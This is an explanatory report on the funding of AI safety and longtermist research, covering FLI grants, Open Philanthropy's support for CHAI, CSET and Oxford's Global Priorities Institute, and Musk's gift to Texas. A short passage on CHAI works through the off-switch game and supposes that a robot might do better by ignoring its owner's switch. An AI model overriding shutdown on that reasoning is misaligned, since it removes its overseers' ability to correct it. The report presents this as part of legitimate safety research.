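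Several winners became important in AI safety, but the best-known of them were already involved in the field before they received grants. Paul Christiano, who received $50,000 as a student at Berkeley, was writing about AI safety before 2015 and later helped to develop the training of AI systems from human feedback. Russell founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016, but he was on the Future of Life Institute's board before Musk gave it any money. Evans, whose project was about learning human values from people's imperfect choices, already worked in Bostrom's circle at Oxford. The grants may have helped all three to do more.

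Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, spent part of his grant on a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field, though Steinhardt was also one of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

The competition's effect on public funders could matter more than any of these careers. Russell persuaded the NSF to include language similar to the institute's in one of its calls for proposals. An NSF official had approached him partly because of the open letter, so the conference probably deserves as much credit as the competition. Open Philanthropy wondered whether the competition had also encouraged a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency, but had no specific evidence that it did.

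A proper test would need a comparison group. The reviewers turned down about 260 applicants, and the most useful to follow would be the finalists who narrowly missed out, because the panel thought them nearly as good as the winners. If half of the winners and half of those finalists were publishing on AI safety five years later, the grants probably changed few careers, however many papers the winners wrote. Even this comparison would miss some effects, because unsuccessful applicants had also spent weeks thinking about AI safety, and some may have continued without a grant. AI also advanced so quickly after 2015 that many computer scientists would have become interested in its safety anyway.

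### Vitalik Buterin's gift and the fellowships

The institute stayed small for several years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* page lists general support grants of between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute a huge quantity of another cryptocurrency, shiba inu.

InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values Vitalik Buterin's gift of shiba inu tokens to the institute at $665.8 million. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), Buterin expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens, and it got roughly $500 million. The $500 million figure fits the institute's accounts better, since its *2023 financial statement* shows net assets of $537 million at the start of 2022, more than 50 times Musk's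 gift.

A year later the institute had only $11.6 million left on its books. It had lost $151 million on investments and granted $373 million to charitable organisations, though much of the grant money probably did not go to outside researchers. InfluenceWatch reports that most of Buterin's gift became an endowment. A related organisation may well hold it, since the institute had net assets of just $1.2 million at the end of 2023 but spent $17.4 million in 2024.

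The Future of Life Institute describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says it helps guarantee the institute's independence. His name is on its fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, whose applicants must propose research on "AI existential safety" and explain how it could make a catastrophe caused by AI less likely. In the 2015 competition, a computer scientist could qualify with a project on making software more reliable. The fellowships require a more direct connection to existential risk, although Buterin attached no conditions to his gift.

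Research also takes a smaller share of the institute's budget than it once did. Research grants made up 89% of its spending in 2015. In 2024, grants to charitable organisations of every kind made up 42%, or $7.3 million, and the institute spent $8.6 million on its other programmes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. MEXC reports that the institute turned to political advocacy after Buterin's gift. The institute reports that in 2025 it did only limited fundraising and covered its deficit from the endowment.

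Musk's gift was for a research programme, so the institute could not have spent it on campaigning. Buterin gave the institute much more freedom, and his money is not reserved for universities. They still benefit through the fellowships and grants such as the $1 million for CSER's director.

### Musk's reputation

Musk's name brought the competition publicity that a small group of volunteers could hardly have got alone, though not always the kind they wanted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* began by saying that he had given the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks". When the institute announced the awards, its president, Max Tegmark, himself raised the obvious comparison with that week's new Terminator film and said that the film's scenario distracted people from the real issues.

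By 2017 Open Philanthropy thought popular articles had become somewhat more accurate about AI safety and more sympathetic to the people worried about it, but it could not say how much the competition had contributed. The open letter probably did more to raise the subject's standing among scientists, since its signatories were respected AI researchers and Musk was not one.

Ough writes that Musk's enthusiasm later became a "reputational hazard" for the Future of Humanity Institute, though this is a journalist's remark about one recipient, not a measurement of the damage. Bostrom was unusually exposed because Musk had publicly praised his book and Oxford had named Musk in the headline of its grant announcement. Most of the other winners were much less closely linked to Musk, who later started his own AI company.

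## Open Philanthropy's grants to American universities: Berkeley, Georgetown and student courses

Open Philanthropy added a little over $1 million to another donor's money in the 2015 competition. It then began to found university centres itself, starting with one for AI safety research at Berkeley in 2016 and another for policy advice at Georgetown in 2019. It awarded the two centres about $120 million by 2021, and far smaller sums for courses and student programmes.

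| Date | Centre | Purpose | Sum | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | Launch | $5,555,550 | Five years |
| 2019 | Berkeley | Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers | $200,000 | Two years |
| January 2021 | Berkeley | Renewal | $11,955,246 | Five years |
| January 2019 | Georgetown | Launch | $55,000,000 | Five years |
| January 2021 | Georgetown | General support | $8,000,000 | Not stated |
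| August 2021 | Georgetown | General support | $38,920,000 | Three years |

### How Open Philanthropy chooses

Open Philanthropy first picks causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and then looks for good grants within them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) defines a cause as important if it substantially affects many individuals, neglected if it gets little attention relative to its importance, especially from other philanthropists, and tractable if it offers clear opportunities for progress. For AI safety in 2016, tractability was probably the hardest test to meet, because few researchers had a clear idea of what would help.

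Open Philanthropy compares grants by their expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. For example, it would consider a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths equally as good as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, because the second also has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000).

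In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. It called this "hits-based" giving and compared it to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. Its examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution in farming, and Katharine McCormick's funding of research on the contraceptive pill. It conceded that survivorship bias might skew such a list, since people remember the gambles that succeeded.

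Coefficient Giving now sounds a little more cautious. In *Hits-Based Giving*, its staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to choose the safer grant. They also list some disappointments, including the advocacy for pandemic preparedness that they funded after COVID-19. Most of the government spending it sought never came.

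One of Open Philanthropy's successes was its funding of David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to design proteins with machine learning. Open Philanthropy made the first of several large grants to the laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. He was already a leader in his field at the time of the first grant, but by Open Philanthropy's account he had struggled to get sustained funding for this approach.

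Individual staff members have a lot of influence over these choices. A grant investigator studies a proposal, forecasts its chances of success and recommends it in an internal report. Senior leaders must formally approve most grants, but they often defer to the person who knows the subject best. Experienced staff can approve some grants themselves. One grant took three days from proposal to approval. Open Philanthropy doesn't seek consensus because it thinks committees tend to remove the unusual ideas that might become major successes.

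This system depends on the investigators' judgment and on whom they know. In 2016 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its programme officers were sometimes friends with many of the people best placed to advise them or receive grants. The statement's writer, who shared a house with friends from the same intellectual circle, argued that excluding friends' advice would mean losing some of the best ideas. Staff had to tell decision-makers about their connections and look for opposing views. Since August 2017 Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funds, so outsiders have to trust that staff make these disclosures and that someone takes them seriously.

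This method is also hard to judge by its results. A grant that achieves nothing may have been a bad idea or a reasonable bet that lost. Over hundreds of similar grants, the forecasts could show whether the investigators have good judgment, but Open Philanthropy has made very few grants the size of Georgetown's.

### Berkeley: a centre led by Stuart Russell

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. Its head, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* calls him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic that the funder knew of. Seven other professors were to take part: three from Berkeley, two from Cornell and two from the University of Michigan. All were computer scientists except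 the Berkeley psychologist Tom Griffiths.

Much of the planned research concerned how a machine could learn human values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns how to get it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. For example, a robot that watched someone get up early every morning to run might infer that the person valued fitness more than sleep.

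People sometimes oversleep when they would rather have gone running, so a machine that treated every action as evidence of a settled preference would learn the wrong values. The researchers therefore planned to study human inconsistency and the limits of human reasoning. They also planned to study goals that include vague terms such as "health" and "death", trade-offs between different people's wishes, and whether values would remain stable over a long time.

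Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* also mentions research on machines that can override their own off-switch. The main idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 20. The robot has three choices:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
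- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which case is true, the owner will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting. The argument also assumes that the owner judges correctly. If the owner makes enough mistakes, the robot may do better by ignoring the switch.

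Open Philanthropy mainly hoped that the centre would make AI safety easier for newcomers to learn about and perhaps choose as a career, that it would let people already in the field spend more time on the subject and do better work, and that having a well-funded centre at a major university would help make the subject an accepted part of computer science. Open Philanthropy was studying the history of field-building at the time, and had the impression that successful donors had very often founded academic centres.

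There was unusually good reason to think that Open Philanthropy's grant paid for work that would not otherwise have been funded. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without much more, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. He had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result because those grants were highly competitive and a decision was months away.

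Russell estimated that a fully funded centre would need $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant provided $1.1 million a year, about 16% of that eventual budget.

With the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The spending criterion is a fair test, because the centre could hardly meet it without other funders. The reputation criterion is weak, since a single adviser chosen by the donor could settle it. Neither measures whether the research made AI safer, though nobody could have measured that after two years.

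Open Philanthropy's next grant, for students and postdoctoral researchers, was small. During the 2015 competition, the donor had estimated that $100,000 a year could pay for one graduate student and perhaps part of another.

The 2021 renewal provided $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual rate of the first grant. Open Philanthropy expected it to let the centre expand its research and train more students. The grant investigator was Nick Beckstead, who had also handled the 2017 and 2018 grants to Bostrom's institute. Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied with the centre's work, but its decision to renew is not independent evidence that the centre succeeded.

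### Georgetown: a centre for policy advice

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown's school of foreign service in Washington, informs American policymakers about AI and other new technologies that affect security. It has received nearly six times as much from Open Philanthropy as the Berkeley centre. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that governments would face growing demands to act on AI, and that the details of their actions could greatly affect its benefits and risks. Good advice might therefore be very valuable, even though nobody could say in 2019 which policies would be best.

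Open Philanthropy also agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that national security officials often paid too much attention to technological superiority. A country can have the best weapons and still suffer an accident or get drawn into an arms race that makes everyone less safe. Open Philanthropy hoped that better-informed officials would take these dangers more seriously.

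As at Berkeley, the choice of leader mattered a great deal. Jason Matheny had directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and Open Philanthropy asked people in defence, intelligence and policy about his reputation. It valued his government experience, his attention to the risks of new technology and his interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. His founding team included a former CIA specialist on Chinese technology, a retired chief judge of the military appeals court and Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy.

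Open Philanthropy's investigator, Luke Muehlhauser, also handled the August 2021 renewal, so one person investigated grants worth $94 million. In 2019, Open Philanthropy publicly acknowledged that it might be too early to give useful advice about AI and that CSET might encourage premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

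Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Five months later Open Philanthropy awarded CSET another $38.9 million. By then Dewey Murdick, one of the founding team, was in charge, and the centre had two years of work to show. Open Philanthropy may well have reconsidered and decided that CSET no longer depended on Matheny. Murdick told the student newspaper that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new one was a validation, according to The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. (The headline figure is about $3 million more than the sum Open Philanthropy lists.)

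The centre grew from two people in 2019 to 63 full-time staff in 2023, when it also had 37 student interns from Georgetown. That year its staff published more than 50 reports, gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times before Congress and other official bodies, according to CSET (2023). They had produced more than 250 reports by the end of 2023. They have translated hundreds of documents, mostly Chinese, that English-speaking researchers could not otherwise read. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records more than 80 further analyses.

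Counts like these measure how much the staff did, but not whether anyone made a better decision as a result. CSET claims that its early research on the supply chain for computer chips laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip-making. That may be true, though many people help write and support a law of that size.

CSET's subjects have also moved somewhat away from Open Philanthropy's original concern. In 2025 it held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", and one of its main reports used nearly 3,000 contract awards to trace how Chinese companies supply AI to the Chinese military, which might seem odd to a reader worried about an excessive focus on superiority. CSET also ran a workshop that year on AI systems that do AI research, and its staff have studied AI accidents and safety standards for years. It chooses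 its subjects partly from the questions policymakers ask, many of which are about China. General support allowed CSET to answer those questions, whether or not Open Philanthropy would have chosen them.

### From Georgetown into the White House

Matheny brought his CSET colleague Benjamin Buchanan, who directed the centre's project on AI and cybersecurity, into the White House. Buchanan joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and other organisations. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

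Critics see a conflict of interest. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that fellows like these might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders" instead of the public, and he named Moskovitz.

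Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner concedes that such ties don't prove a donor dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

The evidence for a financial motive is weak. CSET published a paper on the importance of AI chips in 2020, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and there is no sign that he or Open Philanthropy told Buchanan what to recommend. Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He would have done better to address this earlier, when people he had indirectly funded were working on AI policy in the White House.

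The critics have a stronger case when they say that his money helped decide who advised the government. Open Philanthropy did little to hide this aim. Its 2019 account of the Georgetown grant lists preparing staff, students and faculty for important policy roles as one of CSET's main goals.

Open Philanthropy later supported a more direct route, the Horizon fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in government offices. It gave nearly $3 million for the 2022 class. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a summary of reporting by Politico, alleges that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" by paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, an interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon's representative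 describes the work as bridging two cultures and accepts a comparison with a dating app. The representative says engineers and government managers may want to work together but rarely meet.

Paying a congressional fellow's salary raises a more serious problem than Buchanan's arrangement did. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his pay, so he cost the donor nothing while he worked in government. When a donor pays for a congressional aide, the office gets free expertise it might not have bought, on subjects the donor considers important. Even if the aide is honest and well qualified, the office may spend more time on AI than its voters would choose.

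### Grants for courses and students

Some of Open Philanthropy's university grants were smaller than the cost of one researcher at CSET. In September 2022 it gave Michael Specter $110,000 for two courses on existential risk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which it had already paid him in 2021 to develop and teach. Open Philanthropy had asked for applications to develop courses on subjects related to its own grants, according to its *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT*. It also gave $27,555 for a seminar at Princeton, $1.5 million for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and money for summer fellowships at the University of Chicago.

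Open Philanthropy named Specter as the recipient of the MIT grant. It picked the general subject and the teacher, but MIT still had to be willing to offer the courses. MIT might not have paid for them itself.

The actual cost per student cannot be calculated without enrolment figures. If each course had 15 students, the second MIT grant would come to about $3,700 per student and the Princeton grant to about $1,800. With 50 students in each, they would come to $1,100 and about $550. The Stanford grant paid for a whole initiative, so dividing it by the number of students in a course would not give that course's cost per student.

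Training researchers costs far more per person. Open Philanthropy gave $709,567 to MATS, an independent programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, to keep up to ten mentors and scholars on for longer. That is at least $71,000 each. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, which implies a cost of roughly $89,000 for each person who ends up in the field. A course that cost $3,700 per student would match that figure if about one student in 24 entered the field because of the course.

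That comparison is very rough, and both figures could mislead. People who apply to MATS are usually interested in AI safety already, and many would have entered the field without it. Students who choose a course on existential risk may already be interested too, though fewer of them will have settled on a career. It would be more useful to know how many people changed their plans because of each programme. If a course was full, a donor could estimate this cheaply by also following the students who narrowly missed a place.

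Open Philanthropy also awarded Georgetown $246,564 in December 2021 and $239,061 the following year for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, separate from its grants to CSET.

### University funding in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving still supports university research, but universities are now one of many kinds of recipient. In October 2025 it named nine organisations and researchers as examples of its success in AI safety over ten years. Only two, Percy Liang at Stanford and CSET, are based at universities. Liang received support for Cybench, a set of tests that developers and government institutes use before release to assess how well new AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. The other seven include think tanks, independent research groups and a start-up. The Berkeley centre is not on the list, although the list was a selection meant to attract other donors and not a ranking.

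In 2025 Coefficient Giving also invited proposals for technical AI safety research, while it was increasing its spending on such work. Such a call suits a professor who has one good project and doesn't need a new centre to carry it out. Coefficient Giving also has a partnership with the NSF.

It is hard to tell whether the Berkeley centre still depends on Coefficient Giving. The 2021 renewal was for five years, so it was due to end around the beginning of 2026. The centre had been receiving an average of $2.4 million a year, and would then have needed a further grant, other donors or a smaller staff. Russell's professorship doesn't depend on the grant, but most junior researchers have no such protection.

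CSET has been looking for other sources of money, and Murdick promised in 2023 to diversify its funding. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups in particular need a range of donors, because officials may judge advice partly by who paid for it. The Hewlett Foundation had already given $3 million for CSET's cybersecurity project in 2022 (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*).

Open Philanthropy is still the largest donor in CSET's history. CSET's *Funding Policy* groups its donors into bands by the size of their gifts, and Open Philanthropy is the only one above $10 million. Its three awards to CSET total $102 million. That is between about 61% and 93% of the money from all listed donors, depending on where the other donors' gifts fall within their bands.

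CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 13 donors who gave in 2025, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. CSET may still have been spending earlier grants, which it had expected to last through 2025. Those grants averaged about $14.6 million a year over the seven years from 2019. The 2025 donors gave at least about $2.4 million in total, counting each gift at the bottom of its reported band. They may have given several times that, but unless they did, CSET will have to shrink or find more money once the old grants are gone.

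CSET's new donors also have interests of their own. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was one of the two largest in 2025 and gave at least $1 million. Apple gave between $15,000 and $100,000, and the chip-maker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. CSET advises the government on AI policy and chip exports, which affect these companies' profits more directly than they affect most foundations.

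## Research on the long-term future in philosophy and economics: Oxford and Texas

Open Philanthropy paid for new centres in AI research and policy at Berkeley and Georgetown. Donors faced a different problem in philosophy and economics, which already had plenty of professors and journals but few professors working on the far future. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in 2018 to interest more philosophers and economists in the subject. In 2021 Elon Musk's foundation gave $10 million to the University of Texas at Austin, and reporters traced the money to a group that studies falling birth rates.

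### An institute that philosophers would recognise

GPI's starting question was how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. GPI belonged to the same Faculty of Philosophy as Bostrom's institute, but it hired people with much more conventional careers. Hilary Greaves, its first director, was an Oxford professor of philosophy. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, were associate professors. Greaves's successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, says in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she came on leave from the University of Toronto.

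GPI published a research agenda so that scholars elsewhere could take up its questions. Greaves (2019) writes in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2019* that GPI had chosen longtermism as its main focus and that every researcher had at least one project on it. GPI later explored political institutions and long-range forecasting, and added an agenda in psychology. On its website, GPI said it gave priority to work that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce. This was a test of additionality, like those the Martin School and the 2015 competition used.

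The University of Oxford's announcement, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, names three founding donors. Open Philanthropy gave over £2 million. Luke Ding, an investor, committed over £1 million, which secured the posts of Greaves, MacAskill and Mogensen. Another investor, Shamil Chandaria, committed £1 million towards the institute's long-term stability. Ding said the research would help people like him decide where to donate.

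Open Philanthropy lists six awards to GPI, which come to $17.6 million.

| Date | Sum | Term | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | Five years | Three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | Not stated | More research fellows |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | Four years | General support |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | Two years | General support |
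| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Not stated | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Not stated | Operational costs |

Open Philanthropy was the largest of the founding donors, but at first it provided less than half of GPI's money. By autumn 2019 it had given £2.5 million and private donors £3 million, so its share was about 45%. In the following academic year it awarded another £2.5 million while other donors gave £0.6 million, according to the *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020* (Greaves, 2020). That raised its share to 58%. By the end of 2023 the share would have been at most about 79%, assuming GPI received no further private donations.

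Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) changed more than the terms of its grants did. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* describes the 2018 grant as part of its support for effective altruism. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wanted to increase the number of people doing research on humanity's long-run future, and from 2022 it counted its support for GPI as work on global catastrophic risks. GPI could keep the same research agenda, but that agenda now had to look worthwhile to a funder with a somewhat different purpose.

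### How two questions reached the journals

GPI's researchers posted working papers online, where other scholars could criticise them, and then sent suitable ones to journals. In the best-known paper, Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism. They argue that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is one of the few with the best expected effects on the very long run.

Suppose a donor could either save 200 lives for certain or lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If 100 trillion people would live in the future provided humanity avoids extinction, the second option saves 100,000 lives in expectation, 500 times as many as the first.

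An obvious objection to longtermism is that effects on the far future are nearly impossible to predict. Effective altruists had to answer it if they wanted anyone to act on longtermism, and Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at GPI, tried to state it precisely enough to test. Precision helps because two people who agree that the future is unpredictable can still disagree widely about how much a policy is worth. In a simplified example, a policy improves the world, but in every century there is a fixed chance that some later event wipes out the improvement. If that chance is 10%, the improvement lasts ten centuries on average (1 divided by 0.1). If it is 0.1%, the improvement lasts a thousand centuries on average, which makes the policy worth 100 times as much.

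Tarsney's paper was on GPI's website by September 2019, and *Synthese* published it in 2023. David Thorstad, who joined GPI in 2020, used related reasoning against the case for reducing existential risk. He argued that if the danger of extinction is high in every century, surviving this one gains humanity only a short future. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published his article in 2023.

The second question was how much weight to give to tiny probabilities. Many people find it absurd that the donor in the example above passes up saving 200 lives for certain in favor of a one-in-a-billion chance, but the mistake is surprisingly hard to identify. Exchanging a certain benefit for one that is ten times as large but 1% less likely to arrive looks like a good trade, and so does each further exchange on the same terms. After 1,000 such exchanges, the chance of getting anything is about one in 23,000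 (0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times).

Someone who accepts every exchange ends up trading a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Avoiding it means refusing at least one exchange, and so judging that a tenfold gain is not worth a 1% loss of probability.

Nick Beckstead and GPI's Teruji Thomas wrote a working paper on whether any decision theory can avoid fanaticism without unacceptable implications, and *Noûs*, a leading philosophy journal, published it in 2024. Hayden Wilkinson had already defended fanaticism in *Ethics* in 2022, though he may well have written much of that article before he joined GPI in August 2021. In 2024 *Noûs* also published an article on two arguments for fanaticism by Russell, who was not on GPI's staff. By then fanaticism had become an ordinary subject of dispute among philosophers.

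Beckstead also investigated the 2018 and 2021 grants to GPI for Open Philanthropy, GPI's largest funder. Between those two grants, GPI published a working paper by Beckstead. The paper's acceptance by *Noûs* is better evidence of its quality than its place in GPI's series, because journals have their own reviewers.

GPI's researchers also argued against longtermism, its central idea, so its donors evidently paid for criticism of the idea as well as work in favour of it. Besides his article on extinction risk, Thorstad wrote one, accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, arguing that strong longtermism applies to far fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. One of his reasons is that people choose only among options they have thought of, and the option that would do most for the distant future may not be among them. Mogensen argued that even if longtermists are right about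 which outcomes are best, it does not follow that people ought to bring them about.

### What the publication list shows

The Global Priorities Institute rarely measured anything beyond the number of papers. In a review of 2020 and 2021, it called such counts "crude indicators" because they ignore quality, citations and influence on philanthropy. It started to design better measures but stopped when its research manager resigned.

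The final publication list of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) includes 40 philosophy papers on future generations, longtermism and population. Journals had published or accepted 19 of them, seven were book chapters, and the other 14 were working papers or technical reports. All but a few of the 40 have an author on GPI's staff. This is a good record for a small institute with a new subject, especially as the journals include some of the most selective in philosophy.

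In 2020 a journal asked for a revised version of the paper on strong longtermism, but the paper came out only in 2025, as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection that Greaves edited with Thorstad and Jacob Barrett. Scholars outside GPI had agreed to write 29 of the book's 33 planned chapters.

The record in economics is harder to credit to GPI. The list has four papers from the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, three of the discipline's top journals. None has an author on GPI's staff. Research affiliates wrote three of them and an outside economist wrote the fourth. GPI may have encouraged some of this work, but other institutions paid the authors' salaries.

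### Bringing in scholars from outside

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wanted other universities to produce most of the research eventually, so it put a lot of effort into hosting visitors. In summer 2019, 14 early-career researchers came for up to about eight weeks. Each worked with a member of staff on a project from the agenda, often one unconnected to their previous research, and GPI gave a prize for the best write-up. A four-week version in 2021 had 26 participants. According to GPI, a later fellowship offered graduate students travel, accommodation and a £5,000 stipend from the Forethought Foundation, a neighbouring organisation.

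GPI also awarded doctoral scholarships in philosophy and economics and ran an essay prize for master's students in philosophy. Three online workshops between December 2020 and June 2021 attracted 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside GPI. That year other scholars contributed eight papers to GPI's series, several as a fairly direct result of meeting its staff.

GPI's most impressive results with students came from a programme for economists who had not yet begun a doctorate. GPI lists 14 placements for the programme's alumni, including Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago and MIT. But GPI presumably chose applicants who were already strong, and the list doesn't show how many of these alumni still work on the long-term future.

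GPI worried that this success with academics might take it too far from effective altruism. Its plans for 2022 warned of becoming too "ivory-tower" and proposed that people who made practical decisions about effective altruist priorities should have closer contact with its researchers and help steer their work. Open Philanthropy staff would have been natural candidates. No donor seems to have demanded this, and GPI proposed it to make the research useful, but it would have given funders another way to influence the agenda.

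### The closure in 2025

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Its history gives no reason for the closure. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had closed the year before, after long quarrels with the same faculty, but GPI showed no comparable signs of conflict. Three philosophers joined GPI between August 2021 and January 2022, while FHI was under a hiring freeze.

A lack of money is a more likely explanation, although the evidence is circumstantial. The 2021 grant was for four years and would have ended about June 2025, a month or so before the closure. If spread evenly, the 2021 and 2022 grants together would have provided about £1.6 million a year until August 2024, then £0.6 million a year until June 2025. GPI also had £4.5 million from two awards in 2023, but those had no stated term, and it may have spent them by 2025. Open Philanthropy lists no award to GPI after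 October 2023.

On the other hand, Open Philanthropy had made three awards worth $7.9 million in the 14 months up to that October, which suggests it was not losing interest. The university or GPI's own leaders may have made the decision for other reasons.

Whatever the reason for closing GPI, the way its posts were funded made it easy. Open Philanthropy's first two grants were for early-career researchers without tenure. When fixed-term contracts end, a university can stop the work without dismissing anyone, and it has to find its own money only if it wants to continue. Respectable publications could lead the faculty to tolerate GPI, but they didn't oblige the faculty to take over the salaries. An endowment for several of these posts might have created that obligation, but at a 4% payout GPI would have needed £25 million to provide £1 million a year.

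GPI has no named successor. It has left its agendas and papers online, expects interested researchers elsewhere to continue many of its projects, and keeps a mailing list for any future effort with the same mission. Some of its staff already had other posts. By early 2025, Greaves was a professor at both Oxford and the Institute for Future Studies, according to GPI.

### Musk's gift to the University of Texas

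The Population Wellbeing Initiative, led by the economist Dean Spears, is a joint project of the economics department and the Population Research Center at the University of Texas at Austin. On its website, quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Wants More Babies Being Born*, it describes itself as a network of researchers in economics, demography and "social welfare evaluation", the study of how to compare societies by how well people's lives go.

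Oxford announced GPI's donors when the institute opened, but the Texas gift became known through a tax filing. In it, the Musk Foundation recorded giving the university $10 million in 2021 to "support research programs", a description that would fit almost any work at a university. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations. See Details* calls it the foundation's largest gift to higher education.

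Bloomberg connected the money to the initiative through academic documents and interviews with more than a dozen demographers. The university declined to comment, citing Texas laws on donor privacy, according to The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk's concerns over declining fertility*. When a Twitter user praised the gift as a sign that Musk cared about his species, Musk answered, "I care very much" (Benzinga's *Elon Musk Is Silently Turning Population Crisis Talk Into Action*). The connection is therefore fairly secure, but outsiders cannot tell whether he restricted the money to a topic.

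Spears and his colleagues study what happens if birth rates stay low. A country's population stays steady if women have about 2.1 children on average. If they have 1.5, each generation is roughly 29% smaller than the last, and after ten generations, or about 300 years, a generation is less than 4% of the original size. Laffaz quotes a projection from one of the initiative's papers that "humanity is four-fifths over". If 120 billion people have been born so far, that would leave about 30 billion to come.

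In a 2022 article in *Demography*, Spears and his co-authors argue that birth rates will not necessarily recover enough on their own for long-term population growth, even if people from large families have large families themselves and gradually become a bigger share of the population. In other work, he and his colleagues compare the effects of a shrinking population on the climate and on productivity, since fewer people produce fewer emissions but also fewer inventions.

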